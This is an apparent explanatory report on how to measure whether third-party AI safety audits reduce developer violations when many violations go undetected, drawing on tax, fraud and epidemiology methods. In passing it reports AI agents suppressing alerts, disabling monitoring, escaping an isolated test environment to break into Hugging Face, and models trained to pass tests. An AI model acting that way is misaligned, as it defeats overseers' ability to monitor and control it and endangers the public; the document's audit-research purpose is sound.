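# Estimating the effect of third-party AI safety audits when violations are unobserved and developer data is closed

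## What does it mean to say that a safety audit worked?

In a third-party AI safety audit, an outside body examines an AI company's safety claims, systems and practices against a stated standard. The practice is new and spreading. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations that will assess parts of its safety work from within, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. People who favour audits mostly expect them to make developers behave more safely than they otherwise would. To test this, a researcher must first decide which behaviour to measure and what to compare it with.

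### Developers, safety frameworks and audits

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds AI systems at or near the state of the art. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses size instead, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025).

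Many of these companies have published a safety framework, a policy on which dangers they test for and what they will do when they find them. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) report in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that 12 companies had one in May 2025. A typical clause commits the company to applying a named safeguard before release if a model can give real help with a biological weapon. Frameworks began as voluntary promises, but under SB 53 a large developer that fails to follow its own framework now faces a civil penalty, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill.

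The word "audit" covers many kinds of work. Brundage and colleagues use it only for "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims" combined with an evaluation of systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors must also have deep and secure access to non-public information. Verification means checking whether a particular claim is true, such as how much computing power went into a training run, while evaluation means measuring the properties of a system or an organisation. In their view, no audit of this kind existed at the end of 2025, although outside bodies were already doing narrower assessments with widely varying access.

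A test of one model covers much less than an audit of the company that built it. A tester might send a chatbot several hundred requests for help with a cyberattack and count the refusals. The count describes that chatbot, with those settings, in that week. Brundage and colleagues list several ways such a result can be correct but mislead people about the company. Developers run many models at once, including internal ones with wider permissions than the public product, and they change the filters and tools around a model after the test. A company can also guard its public product well but leave its model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, open to theft. An audit of the organisation therefore examines how the company decides on releases and responds to incidents, and what it uses its computing hardware for.

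OpenAI's November agreements fall between the two. METR, one of the four assessors, will examine alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, another assessor, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained of "very narrow scopes". Even if all four assessors reported good results, much of the company would remain unexamined.

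### What counts as a violation

One measure of a developer's behaviour is how often it commits violations. A violation is an act or omission that breaks a law, the developer's safety framework or another standard set in advance, whether or not anyone notices.

The simplest kind of violation is a skipped evaluation. Google's framework commits it to evaluating a model again when an update brings meaningful new capabilities or a material rise in performance. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first pointed to its evaluations of the older model and later said it had run additional ones, according to Gallagher's article for the watchdog group the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.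 If the additional evaluations did not cover what the framework requires, Google violated it, but outsiders have only the company's word on whether they did.

A developer may also promise to monitor the models its staff use internally and then fail to do so, even if nobody decides to switch the monitoring off. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring inside the company, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

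The third kind is an agent acting outside its authorised scope, meaning the tasks and systems its developer allows it to touch. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that should have stayed in an isolated test environment reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). California's lawsuit over the attack is at an early stage, and no court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

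Researchers have to fix the standard in advance because developers can rewrite their own rules. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development when it could not meet its safety thresholds. Conduct that breached the old policy may comply with the new one, so a researcher who grades each year against that year's policy could record an improvement even though the company's conduct hadn't changed. Gallagher similarly complains that an auditor would probably find Anthropic compliant with the separate, thinner framework it wrote to satisfy SB 53, because that framework is easy to comply with. A low violation rate is evidence only that a company follows its framework, not that the framework is good enough to contain the risk. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews, which check the first, from adequacy reviews, which check the second.

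People can also agree on the facts and still dispute whether a violation occurred. OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and treated it as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project claimed that, at that risk level, the company's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, which OpenAI had not put in place. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said the safeguards applied only to models that can also work independently for long periods. The company believed that this model could not, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to assess that ability (Fortune, 2026). Researchers studying violations need to set a rule for such cases before they look at the results.

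### The missing counterfactual and the missing outcome

For a given model release, the developer either runs every evaluation its framework requires or commits a violation by skipping at least one. Its choice may depend on whether an auditor examines the release, so each release has two of what statisticians call potential outcomes, one with an audit and one without. If a violation is scored as 1 and no violation as 0, the effect of the audit on that release is the score with the audit minus the score without it. The effect is −1 if the audit prevented a violation, 0 if it made no difference, and +1 if it caused one.

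The same idea extends to many units, which may be companies, models, deployments or runs. The true violation rate, V, is the share of units in which a violation occurred. Write V₁ for the rate in a set of units when outsiders audit them, and V₀ for the rate the same units would have had without the audit. The average effect is

V₁ − V₀

and a negative number means that the audit reduced violations. If 2 of 10 audited releases involve a violation, and 5 of the same 10 would have done so without the audit, the effect is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. A quantity of this sort, stated exactly before anyone collects data, is an estimand.

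Nobody can observe V₀ for units that outsiders audited, because it is the counterfactual: what would have happened to those units without the audit. Researchers have to estimate it from other companies or from the same company in an earlier year, and either comparison can be biased. Companies that invite auditors may already be more careful than those that don't, while others invite them after a bad year. OpenAI announced its assessors four months after the Hugging Face attack, in the week California sued it, and it had been strengthening its own safeguards in the meantime. If its agents behave better in 2027, a comparison with 2026 will not separate the assessors' effect from the effects of other changes.

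The second gap concerns V₁, which looks observable and mostly isn't. People find and record only some violations. Call the share they find the detection rate, s, and the share of units with a recorded violation r. If there are no false alarms,

r = V × s

so a true rate of 20% and a detection rate of one half give a recorded rate of 10%. The subscripts carry over: s₁ and r₁ with an audit, s₀ and r₀ without. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI learned of the July attack from Hugging Face, days later. Had the victim not noticed, the violation might never have entered anybody's count. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*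 cautions that these are cases the company itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Even as a count of lost control, the figure covers only what OpenAI noticed and chose to disclose.

Closing one gap does not close the other. An experimenter who assigned audits by lottery would have a sound comparison group but would still see only r₁ and r₀. A perfect monitor inside every audited company would reveal V₁ but not V₀.

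Both are problems of identification, which concerns whether the available data and stated assumptions would determine the estimand even with unlimited observations. Suppose the recorded rate is 10%. The true rate could be 10% with perfect detection, or 50% with one violation in five detected. Ten thousand more observations would make the estimate of the recorded rate more precise, but they wouldn't show which true rate is correct. Only information or an assumption about s can narrow the range of possible true rates.

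### Four effects that share a name

"The effect of audits" can refer to at least four estimands, and an invented example shows how much they can differ. In the example, an industry has three developers. A and B are alike and large enough to fall under an audit law, but C is too small. Each runs 100 internal deployments a year, and a violation is a deployment that nobody monitors. Before the law, A and B each leave 20 deployments unmonitored a year, and C leaves 40.

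Under the law, an auditor picks one of the two large developers, A or B, at random. Both tighten their monitoring because they know they may be picked, so B ends the year with 10% of its deployments unmonitored even though it is not audited. The auditor picks A but examines only its flagship product. A's engineers neglect the internal tools while they prepare the flagship, and A ends the year at 16%. If the auditor had also examined the internal tools, A would have ended at 6%. Meanwhile, the cost of compliance pushes half of A's and B's work to C, which now runs 200 deployments and still leaves 40% of them unmonitored.

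| Effect of | Comparison | Violation rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being audited | A when picked, against A under the same law but not picked | 10% → 16% | +6 points |
| The threat of audit | B under the law but not picked, against B with no law | 20% → 10% | −10 points |
| A stricter audit over a weaker one | A with internal tools examined, against A with only the flagship examined | 16% → 6% | −10 points |
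| An audit regime on the whole industry | All three developers with the law, against all three without it | 27% → 31% | +4 points |

One analyst compares A before and after the law, finds a fall from 20% to 16%, and concludes that audits work. Another compares A with B in the same year and finds that the audited company did worse. Both calculations are correct, but the first measures the combined effect of the audit and the threat of one, while the second measures only the effect of the audit.

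A developer deciding whether to invite an auditor cares about the first estimand, a regulator choosing how deep an audit should go cares about the third, and a legislature ought to care most about the fourth. The fourth is the hardest to estimate because it includes spillovers, the effects of audits on unaudited companies. The flow of work to C is an extreme version of a concern raised by Brundage and colleagues, who warn that partial participation could put responsible developers at a disadvantage while the public stays exposed to the industry's weakest members.

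### How an audit could change behaviour

Some of the effect may come before any auditor arrives. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees tended to perform better when they expected an audit. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), an auditor's own account of why its work might help, describes a similar effect in AI, where a company that expects to lose money or reputation if it fails has reason to train and release models more carefully. This deterrence requires a fair chance of detection and consequences serious enough to matter to the company. Gallagher doubts that the consequences are serious enough, since the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

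Auditors can also find faults that the developer then repairs. Pre-release testing by the British and US governments found safety issues that developers then fixed, according to Brundage and colleagues. Reviewers may also hear things from employees that senior management has not. How often developers make such repairs is much less certain. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Casper and colleagues looked at 179 significant-risk findings by outside evaluators and found no specific, proportionate and publicly documented company response to 154 of them. Companies may have fixed some of those faults without saying so, so they did not necessarily ignore all 154.

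If V records only whether a model ever had a violation, it will miss much of the benefit of repair. Suppose an auditor discovers that a developer skipped a test, and the developer then runs it. The violation still happened, but the audit shortened it and may have prevented the next one. Counting weeks in violation would capture more of this benefit.

More drastically, an audit can change a release decision. Under the options that Homewood and colleagues set out, a developer could agree to delay a model until it complies in all areas, delay it until it complies in key areas, or not delay it at all. Apollo Research observed in 2023 that auditors could only make recommendations and that developers made the decisions. In 2026, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a former head of responsible AI strategy at Meta, still held that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior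 without a complementary suite of tools" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*). A delay can prevent harm without preventing a violation, since a dangerous model may comply with a weak framework. In that case V would understate what the audit achieved.

Audits can also do harm. An auditor may pass a company that is not complying, which falsely reassures managers, customers and officials. Auditors who depend on a few large clients have a financial reason to be lenient. Apollo Research adds that developers may do less safety work because they count on auditors to catch problems, or may use the audit as a shield against liability.

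Developers can also shift effort towards whatever the auditor examines, as developer A did. An AI developer that knows the tests can also train its models, deliberately or not, to pass them. Homewood and colleagues expect some employees to withhold or alter what they tell reviewers, because they fear retaliation or because evidence that the company knew of a hazard and did nothing could later help prove negligence in court. When that happens, the auditor finds less even though the violations continue.

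## Why can't recorded violations show whether audits work?

An audit can change both how many violations a developer commits and how many of them anyone notices. The recorded rate reflects both changes, so it can rise when a developer behaves better and fall when it behaves worse.

### How a safer company can look worse

Suppose a developer runs 100 internal deployments a year and, without an audit, leaves 40 of them unmonitored. Staff notice and record a quarter of these lapses, so the company's records contain 10. With an audit the developer takes more care and leaves only 30 unmonitored. But auditors are now reading the logs, and between them auditors and staff find 60% of the lapses, which makes 18. With no false alarms,

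r₀ = V₀ × s₀ = 40% × 25% = 10%

r₁ = V₁ × s₁ = 30% × 60% = 18%

The audit prevented a quarter of the violations, but the recorded rate nearly doubled. Anyone who compared only the two recorded rates would conclude that the audit had made the company less safe.

The rise of 8 points has two parts:

r₁ − r₀ = s₁(V₁ − V₀) + (s₁ − s₀)V₀

The term s₁(V₁ − V₀) is the real improvement multiplied by the share of violations that people now find, which here is 60% of −10 points, or −6 points. The term (s₁ − s₀)V₀ is the increase in recorded violations that extra detection would produce if the company hadn't changed, which is 35% of 40 points, or +14 points. Recorded violations rise whenever the effect of extra detection is larger than that of the improvement.

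In *Do Third-Party Web Traffic Estimates Preserve Causal Variation?*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) derive the same condition for firms that estimate website traffic from partial data. In their invented example, a start-up's true visits rise from 1,000 to 1,200 after another site features it. The new visitors are easier to observe, so the share of visits the measuring firm sees rises from 10% to 15%. The firm assumes the share has risen to 20%, so it reports a fall from 1,000 visits to 900. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also show that a comparison group does not automatically remove the error, which matters for difference-in-differences studies of audits.

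Since V = r/s, the audit reduced violations if r₁/s₁ is smaller than r₀/s₀. Rearranging gives a break-even rule:

s₁/s₀ > r₁/r₀

True violations fell only if detection improved by a larger factor than recorded violations rose. In the example, detection improved by a factor of 2.4 and recorded violations rose by a factor of 1.8, so true violations fell. If auditors and staff had found only 45% of the lapses, detection would also have improved by a factor of 1.8, and the audit would have changed nothing despite the same 18 recorded lapses. If they had found less than 45%, true violations would have increased.

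A fall in recorded violations is easier to interpret. If detection did not get worse, true violations must have fallen by at least the same proportion. But an audit can make detection worse, for instance if employees start withholding information from reviewers, as Homewood and colleagues expect some to do. If concealment cut the detection rate from 25% to 16%, recorded violations could fall from 10% to 8% while true violations rose from 40% to 50%.

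### Tax, pollution, disease and crime

Tax researchers have faced this problem for decades, because an evader whom the tax authority misses looks like an honest taxpayer. Feinstein (1991) studied audits by the US Internal Revenue Service in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*. In one example, which he calls extreme, researchers can estimate only the product of the evasion rate and the detection rate. Other statistical models let researchers estimate both rates, but he warns that absolute levels remain hard to establish. He also found that differences between tax examiners explained at least as much of the variation in detected evasion as differences between taxpayers. A comparison of two AI developers with different auditors could similarly mistake a difference between the auditors for a difference between the developers.

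Detection also depends on what inspectors stand to gain or lose. *Compliance Bias and Environmental (In)Justice* (Konisky and Reenock, 2013) examines how American states enforce the federal Clean Air Act. Enforcement data alone cannot show whether a firm with a clean record obeyed the law or an officer failed to record a violation. Senior managers have a particular reason to overlook violations, because legislatures and federal overseers judge agencies partly by their compliance rates. The study found that officers were more likely to miss violations in Hispanic communities, but not in African American ones. An AI auditor who depends on a developer for future contracts has a similar reason to find few violations.

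Doctors who screen more people find more disease even when no more people are ill. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, undercounting was the more serious problem. According to *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020), Illinois had tested only about 0.5% of its population by 6 April 2020, and the reported infection rate was lower than the true one.

Crime statistics depend on victims' willingness to call the police, which varies between places and over time, as *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) describes. *Surveying Residential Burglaries* (2012) cites evidence that residents may become more likely to report crimes when the police mobilise. If so, a city that hires more officers could record more burglaries even if no more occurred. AI company employees might likewise report more lapses once they have an independent auditor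 to report them to.

Police records omit people whom officers never stopped, a gap that Knox, Lowe and Mummolo examined in 2020. If officers are biased in choosing whom to stop, a study of only the recorded stops will miss that part of the bias. An auditor's files can have a similar gap, because they cover only the models and deployments that somebody chose to examine.

### What the records alone permit

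More observations cannot solve identification problems. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) recommends approaching these problems by starting with assumptions that nearly everyone would accept, reporting the full range of answers consistent with them, and only then adding stronger assumptions.

Without false alarms, every recorded violation is real, so the true rate is at least as high as the recorded one. If the recorded rates of 10% and 18% are exact and nothing is known about detection, V₁ lies between 18% and 100%, and V₀ between 10% and 100%. The effect V₁ − V₀ could then be as low as 18 − 100 = −82 percentage points or as high as 100 − 10 = +90. This range is only slightly narrower than the −100 to +100 that would be possible with no data at all.

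Manski and Molinari faced the same problem when estimating COVID-19 infection rates. Without an assumption about untested people, the bounds on the infection rate in Illinois were more than 99 percentage points apart. They then assumed that positive results were always right, that 10% to 40% of negative results were wrong, and that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people. The last assumption was easy to defend because doctors mostly tested people with symptoms or known contact with an infected person. Under these assumptions, the infection rate was between 0.1% and 51.7%.

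The same procedure works for the audit example. Each row of the table keeps the assumptions in the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Lowest effect | Highest effect |
|---|---|---|
| There are no false alarms | −82 points | +90 points |
| The audit does not make detection worse | −82 points | +44 points |
| Without an audit, people find 20% to 50% of violations | −32 points | +40 points |
| With an audit, people find 50% to 80% of violations | −27.5 points | +16 points |

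In the last row, a recorded rate of 10% implies a V₀ between 20% and 50% if s₀ is between 20% and 50%. A recorded rate of 18% implies a V₁ between 22.5% and 36% if s₁ is between 50% and 80%. The effect of audits therefore ranges from 22.5 − 50 = −27.5 points at best to 36 − 20 = +16 points at worst.

The bounds on the audit's effect still include zero, so a reader could accept all four assumptions and not know whether the audit helped. The assumed detection rates allow s₁/s₀ to be anything from 1 to 4, which includes the break-even value of 1.8.

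Assuming narrower ranges for s₀ and s₁ would give a clearer answer but would be harder to believe, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". *Partial Identifiability in Discrete Data With Measurement Error* (Finkelstein, Adams and colleagues, 2020) expresses each assumption as a constraint and computes the lowest and highest answers that satisfy all of them. An analyst can then remove one assumption and see how much the conclusion depended on it.

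### Assumptions that would settle the sign

A researcher can learn whether the audit helped by showing that the ratio between s₀ and s₁ is above or below 1.8, without knowing either value exactly.

Researchers could assume that detection was equally good with and without the audit. The ratio would then be 1, and the rise in recorded violations would mean that true violations rose too. This assumption is implausible when auditors supply many of the records. It is easier to defend if researchers count only violations discovered in ways the audit does not affect, such as through reports from outside victims. Hugging Face's discovery of the July attack is an example. Outsiders may notice a break-in but will rarely notice that a developer skipped an evaluation, so this count would cover fewer violations.

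Recorded crime rose in Uruguay after the country reformed its criminal procedure in November 2017, but the reform might merely have changed how people report crimes. *Randomization Inference for Before-and-After Studies with Multiple Units* (2024) gives two facts against that explanation. The reform let people report offences directly to prosecutors, but nearly all reports still went to the national police. And officers already had tablets for filing reports at the scene when the reform began. To defend the assumption of equal detection, an audit study would need comparable evidence that logging rules, reporting channels and staff incentives had stayed the same.

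A researcher could instead try to show that detection improved by more than a factor of 1.8. If people find at least half of violations under audit, s₀, the share they find without one, must be below about 28% to guarantee this. Measuring detection only among audited companies would not be enough, because even if auditors found every violation, the audit would have reduced violations only if people found fewer than 56% without it. Back-checks or seeded violations could supply the missing rates if researchers used them in both groups.

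*Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (2025) separates real changes from false reports by looking at outcomes that only a real change would affect. For example, a developer should stop runaway agents sooner if it monitors more of its agents, but not if it only makes its records look better. This method requires some knowledge of how much sooner monitoring normally ends such incidents, and it fails if the audit also shortens them in some other way.

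Audits could increase violations, because developers can neglect whatever the auditor isn't examining. Assuming that audits never increase violations would therefore assume much of what the study is supposed to find out.

### False alarms

Auditors can also record violations that did not happen. They may misread a log, or apply a clause to a model it was never meant to cover. OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how easily people can disagree about the scope of a clause. Let f be the share of units without a violation that auditors or others nevertheless record as having one. The recorded rate becomes

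r = Vs + (1 − V)f

and, as long as s is greater than f, the true rate is

V = (r − f)/(s − f)

In the earlier example, the developer's true rate falls from 40% to 30% while detection rises from 25% to 60%. If there are no false alarms without the audit, but auditors wrongly flag 10% of the deployments that staff monitored properly, the recorded rate rises from 10% to 25%, of which 18 points are real violations and 7 are false alarms. The recorded rate has risen by a factor of 2.5 and detection by a factor of 2.4, so the simple break-even rule would imply that the audit had increased violations, when it had reduced them by a quarter. The corrected formula gives the true rate under audit: (25 − 10)/(60 − 10) = 30%.

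False alarms matter most when violations are rare. Consider a case where 1% of deployments involve a violation, and auditors find 60% of these violations but wrongly flag 5% of the other deployments. They would record violations in about 5.6% of deployments, and nearly nine in ten of those records would be false.

Mistaken records of violations also weaken the worst-case bounds. The limits of −82 and +90 depended on every recorded violation being real. If nothing is known about f either, all the recorded violations could be mistakes, and the effect could again be anywhere from −100 to +100 points. Feinstein assumed that tax examiners never reported evasion where there was none. He said this assumption agreed with the agency's "folklore" but thought it worth investigating.

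The false-alarm rate, f, may well be higher for audited companies because more people are examining them. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) analyses a mathematical model of automated alerts in which one group is watched two to four times as much as another. Near some alert thresholds, the more closely watched group receives more than 20 times as many false alerts. Safety audits rely more on human judgement, so that figure does not apply to them, but a researcher should not assume that f is the same for audited and unaudited companies.

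Letting the developer appeal each finding to a second reviewer would reduce false alarms. It could also lower s, because a company with good lawyers may persuade the reviewer to drop correct findings.

### Corrections when the error depends on the audit

Statisticians call a wrongly recorded yes-or-no outcome misclassified. If misclassification is the same with and without treatment, it does limited damage. Jiang and Ding (2019), in *Measurement errors in the binary instrumental variable model*, show for one common study design that it biases the estimated effect towards zero. The same is true of a simple comparison of recorded rates, where

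r₁ − r₀ = (s − f)(V₁ − V₀)

If half of all violations are found and there are no false alarms, a true fall of 10 points appears as a fall of 5. The estimate is too small but has the right sign.

A standard correction re-examines a sample of cases, estimates the error rates s and f from it, and adjusts the recorded rates. *Integrating Misclassified EHR Outcomes with Validated Outcomes from a Non-probability Sample* (2025) explains that this correction assumes both error rates are the same in the two groups being compared. Audits don't fit this assumption, because one of their purposes is to find more violations.

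*Estimating the average treatment effect in cluster-randomized trials with misclassified outcomes* (Isenberg, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. Its method comes from a randomised trial in children's clinics, where clinicians were supposed to counsel parents on storing firearms safely and offer them free cable locks. Some clinics received a reminder in their electronic records, while others also received practical support. At every visit, clinicians recorded whether they had delivered the programme, but the support could affect what they recorded as well as what they did. The researchers also surveyed parents, but only a minority replied. The method uses those replies to estimate how reliable the clinicians' records are, separately for each group of clinics, then corrects the records for all visits.

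In simulations with 30 clinics and a true effect of about 17 percentage points, the method was almost exactly right on average when it modelled the errors correctly. When the errors also depended on patient and clinic characteristics that the analysis left out, the estimates were about 6 points too low, and intervals meant to contain the true effect 95% of the time did so in only 46% to 85% of runs.

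An audit study could copy this design by having independent reviewers re-examine some deployments at both audited and unaudited developers. The sample doesn't have to be random, and deployments with violations can be more or less likely to enter it. However, among deployments with the same true outcome and modelled characteristics, the existing record must not influence which ones the reviewers see. A developer that offered reviewers mainly deployments with clean records would break this condition. There are also few developers to study. Isenberg and colleagues simulated 30 clinics with at least 100 patients each, whereas only 12 companies had published a safety framework by May 2025.

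### Years without a catastrophe

Counting only catastrophes might seem to avoid the detection problem, because hardly anyone would miss one. The difficulty then is that there are too few observations. Suppose audited developers complete 10 developer-years, such as five companies over two years, without a catastrophe. If the chance of one is p in each developer-year, and the years are independent, the chance of 10 clean years is (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

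p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

At 95% confidence, the clean record is compatible with an annual risk of up to about 26% per developer. A risk that high would produce 10 clean years one time in 20. To bring the upper limit below 1%, researchers would need 299 developer-years without a catastrophe, or about 25 years of data from 12 companies. They would actually need more, because developers use similar methods and could all fail for the same reason.

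Comparing audited with unaudited developers is harder still. Suppose a developer's annual risk of causing a catastrophe is 2% without audits, and audits halve it. Ten unaudited developer-years would pass without a catastrophe 82% of the time, and ten audited ones 90% of the time. The most likely result is no catastrophe in either group, even though the audits greatly reduce the risk.

Near misses, such as an agent that escapes its test environment but does little damage, would give researchers more events to count. But companies notice and disclose only some of them, so comparing near misses again depends on the detection rate.

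## How can undetected violations be estimated?

The true violation rate V equals the recorded rate r divided by the detection rate s, so a researcher who knows s can calculate V. Estimating s is hard because nobody has a list of the missed violations. Economists, biologists and software engineers estimate it by comparing inspectors, studying a sudden rise in scrutiny, measuring how far two searches overlap, or planting faults. Each method requires an assumption about the violations nobody found, and with only a dozen or so AI developers, each also has too little data.

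### Comparing inspectors

Some inspectors find more violations than others, even in similar cases. Feinstein's *Detection Controlled Estimation* (1990) gave its name to a method that uses these differences to estimate how many violations the inspectors missed.

The method has one equation for committing a violation and another for being caught. In the first, the probability Vᵢ that unit i commits a violation depends on facts about the unit, such as a taxpayer's income. In the second, the probability sᵢ that an inspector finds the violation depends on who the inspector is and how complicated the case is. If there are no false alarms, the inspector records a violation with probability Vᵢsᵢ. A clean record means either that there was no violation or that the inspector missed one, so

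P(nothing found) = (1 − Vᵢ) + Vᵢ(1 − sᵢ) = 1 − Vᵢsᵢ

The researcher then looks for the version of the two equations that makes the actual records most probable.

Both probabilities depend only on the product Vᵢsᵢ, so the records alone can't separate the two rates. To separate them, the researcher needs something that changes detection without changing behaviour, or the reverse.

Undetected violations can be estimated by comparing what different auditors find. Suppose two auditors each review a large random sample of one developer's deployments, and auditor A records violations in 18% of them while auditor B records violations in 12%. The true rate is the same in both samples, so A must be finding 1.5 times as many of the violations as B. The true rate must also be at least 18%. But the comparison doesn't show how many violations both auditors would miss. If A finds 90% of all violations,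 the true rate is 20% and B finds 60%. If A finds only 75%, the true rate is 24% and B finds 50%.

Researchers can still get a single estimate by assuming particular mathematical forms for the two equations. Feinstein explains that the model in effect identifies the best examiners in the data, assigns them the highest detection rates and measures everyone else against them. In his tax study, the estimated rate for these examiners ranged from about 75% to over 90%, depending on the version of the model.

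Feinstein used unusually thorough audits of American tax returns from 1982 and 1985. His model allowed for an examiner finding all, part or none of the evasion on a return, and he estimated a separate detection rate for each examiner who had audited at least 15 returns in the sample (43 examiners a year). On average, examiners detected about 50% of evasion. To estimate total evasion, he multiplied detected evasion by 1.94 for 1982 and 1.96 for 1985. He gives 90% confidence intervals of roughly 1.6 to 2.4 for these multipliers, but one of his tables labels the same margins as standard errors, which would make the intervals wider.

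The Internal Revenue Service's own estimates give these figures some independent support. It had calculated its own multipliers, mostly by having examiners with extra information about taxpayers' income recheck a set of returns. It estimated unpaid tax for 1987 at $84.9 billion, close to Feinstein's $83.7 billion. But Feinstein found it "somewhat troubling" that his model gave inflated deductions a slightly lower detection rate than hidden income, since examiners generally believe that deductions are easier to catch because they leave a paper trail. This is one reason he trusted comparisons between examiners more than absolute detection rates.

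Bradford, Kleit and colleagues (2001) used the method for a comparison of this kind in medicine. In *Testing efficacy with detection controlled estimation*, they estimated that remote consultations missed 7% fewer cases of high blood pressure than in-person visits.

Researchers have also built two-equation models of corporate fraud, in which some features of a company affect its temptation to cheat and others affect its chance of being caught. Hahn, Murray and Manolopoulou (2014), in *A Bayesian partial identification approach to inferring the prevalence of accounting misconduct*, tested one such model on simulated companies whose true probability of cheating they knew. The model was very accurate when its equations had the right shape, but its estimates were badly wrong when the straight-line relationships in the simulated data were replaced with wavy ones. A researcher using real data might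 not notice this failure, because the true probabilities would be unknown.

Hahn and colleagues explicitly assumed a detection rate. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had taken published enforcement action over only 0.5% of the company-years in their data. Hahn and colleagues assumed that the SEC detected 30% of misconduct on average and was more likely to detect it at companies that were often in the news. They concluded that no more than 15% of companies were engaging in accounting misconduct. They acknowledge that this result depends largely on the assumed detection rate and an assumed ceiling on any company's probability of cheating.

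AI developers have far fewer auditors than the tax service has examiners, and those auditors mostly look at different things, as METR and Transluce will at OpenAI. If METR recorded more violations than Transluce, it might be better at finding them, or the part it examines might contain more. Two auditors could instead review random samples of the same deployments, but the samples would have to be large. If auditor A found violations in 9 of 50 deployments and auditor B in 6 of 50, A's detection rate would again appear to be 1.5 times B's, but the 95% interval for that ratio would run from about 0.6 to 3.9, so the data wouldn't even show which auditor was better. And an unaudited developer has no outside auditors to compare, so the method does little to reveal s₀.

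### A sudden rise in scrutiny

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen to estimate how much fraud goes undetected in normal times. Andersen collapsed after its client, the energy company Enron, failed in an accounting scandal in 2001. About a fifth of large American public companies had been using Andersen and had to hire new auditors. The new auditors had strong reasons to look hard for old problems, and journalists and investors searched the same companies for similar fraud.

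They start from the definition of conditional probability:

Pr(F) = Pr(F, caught) / Pr(caught given F)

Here F is the event that a company commits fraud. The left side is the true rate V, the numerator is the recorded rate r, and the denominator is the detection rate s, so the equation is again V = r/s.

To estimate s, they counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. These frauds were already under way when scrutiny increased, so the scrutiny could not have deterred them. Dyck and colleagues then assumed that fraud had been equally common among Andersen's clients and other companies, and that the new scrutiny exposed all of it at Andersen's former clients. Under those assumptions, the recorded rate at the former clients is the true rate for both groups, and

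s = (recorded rate at other companies) / (recorded rate at former Andersen clients)

For example, if fraud were found at 9% of the former clients and 3% of the others, the normal detection rate would be one third.

The data covered 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies. The estimated detection rate ranged from 0.29 to 0.52, depending on the kind of misconduct counted. The preferred estimate is 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.45. It combines frauds that auditors caught with corrections to published accounts, because new auditors were most likely to find these. In an average year, 3.39% of large companies were committing securities fraud that somebody later caught. Dividing by the detection rate gives an estimated true rate of about 10%, with a 95% interval from 7% to 14%. The detected frauds were alleged, because the companies settled out of court and no judge established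 intent.

Dyck and colleagues describe the 10% as a lower bound because the new scrutiny probably missed some fraud. Suppose it exposed only 80% of the fraud at former Andersen clients. The true detection rate would then be 0.33 × 0.8, or about 0.26, and the share of companies committing fraud would rise from 10% to nearly 13%. Other companies probably also faced more scrutiny than usual after Enron, which would make the estimate of normal detection too high and the estimate of fraud too low.

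The 10% fraud rate is a lower bound only if Andersen's clients were no more likely to commit fraud than other companies. If they had been 1.5 times as likely, the true detection rate would be about 0.5 and the fraud rate less than 7%. The evidence mostly supports the assumption of equal fraud. Andersen's clients were never significantly worse on eight measures covering 1998 to 2000, including statistical scores designed to predict manipulation from published accounts. From 2004 to 2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded, the two groups' rates of detected fraud did not differ significantly.

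The small number of cases is a bigger worry. One of the two measures behind the preferred figure, fraud caught by auditors, included only 21 cases. On that measure alone, the detection rate was 0.29, but it doubled to 0.59 when Dyck and colleagues left out communications and transport companies. The rate from the other measure, corrections to accounts, was based on 168 cases and hardly changed.

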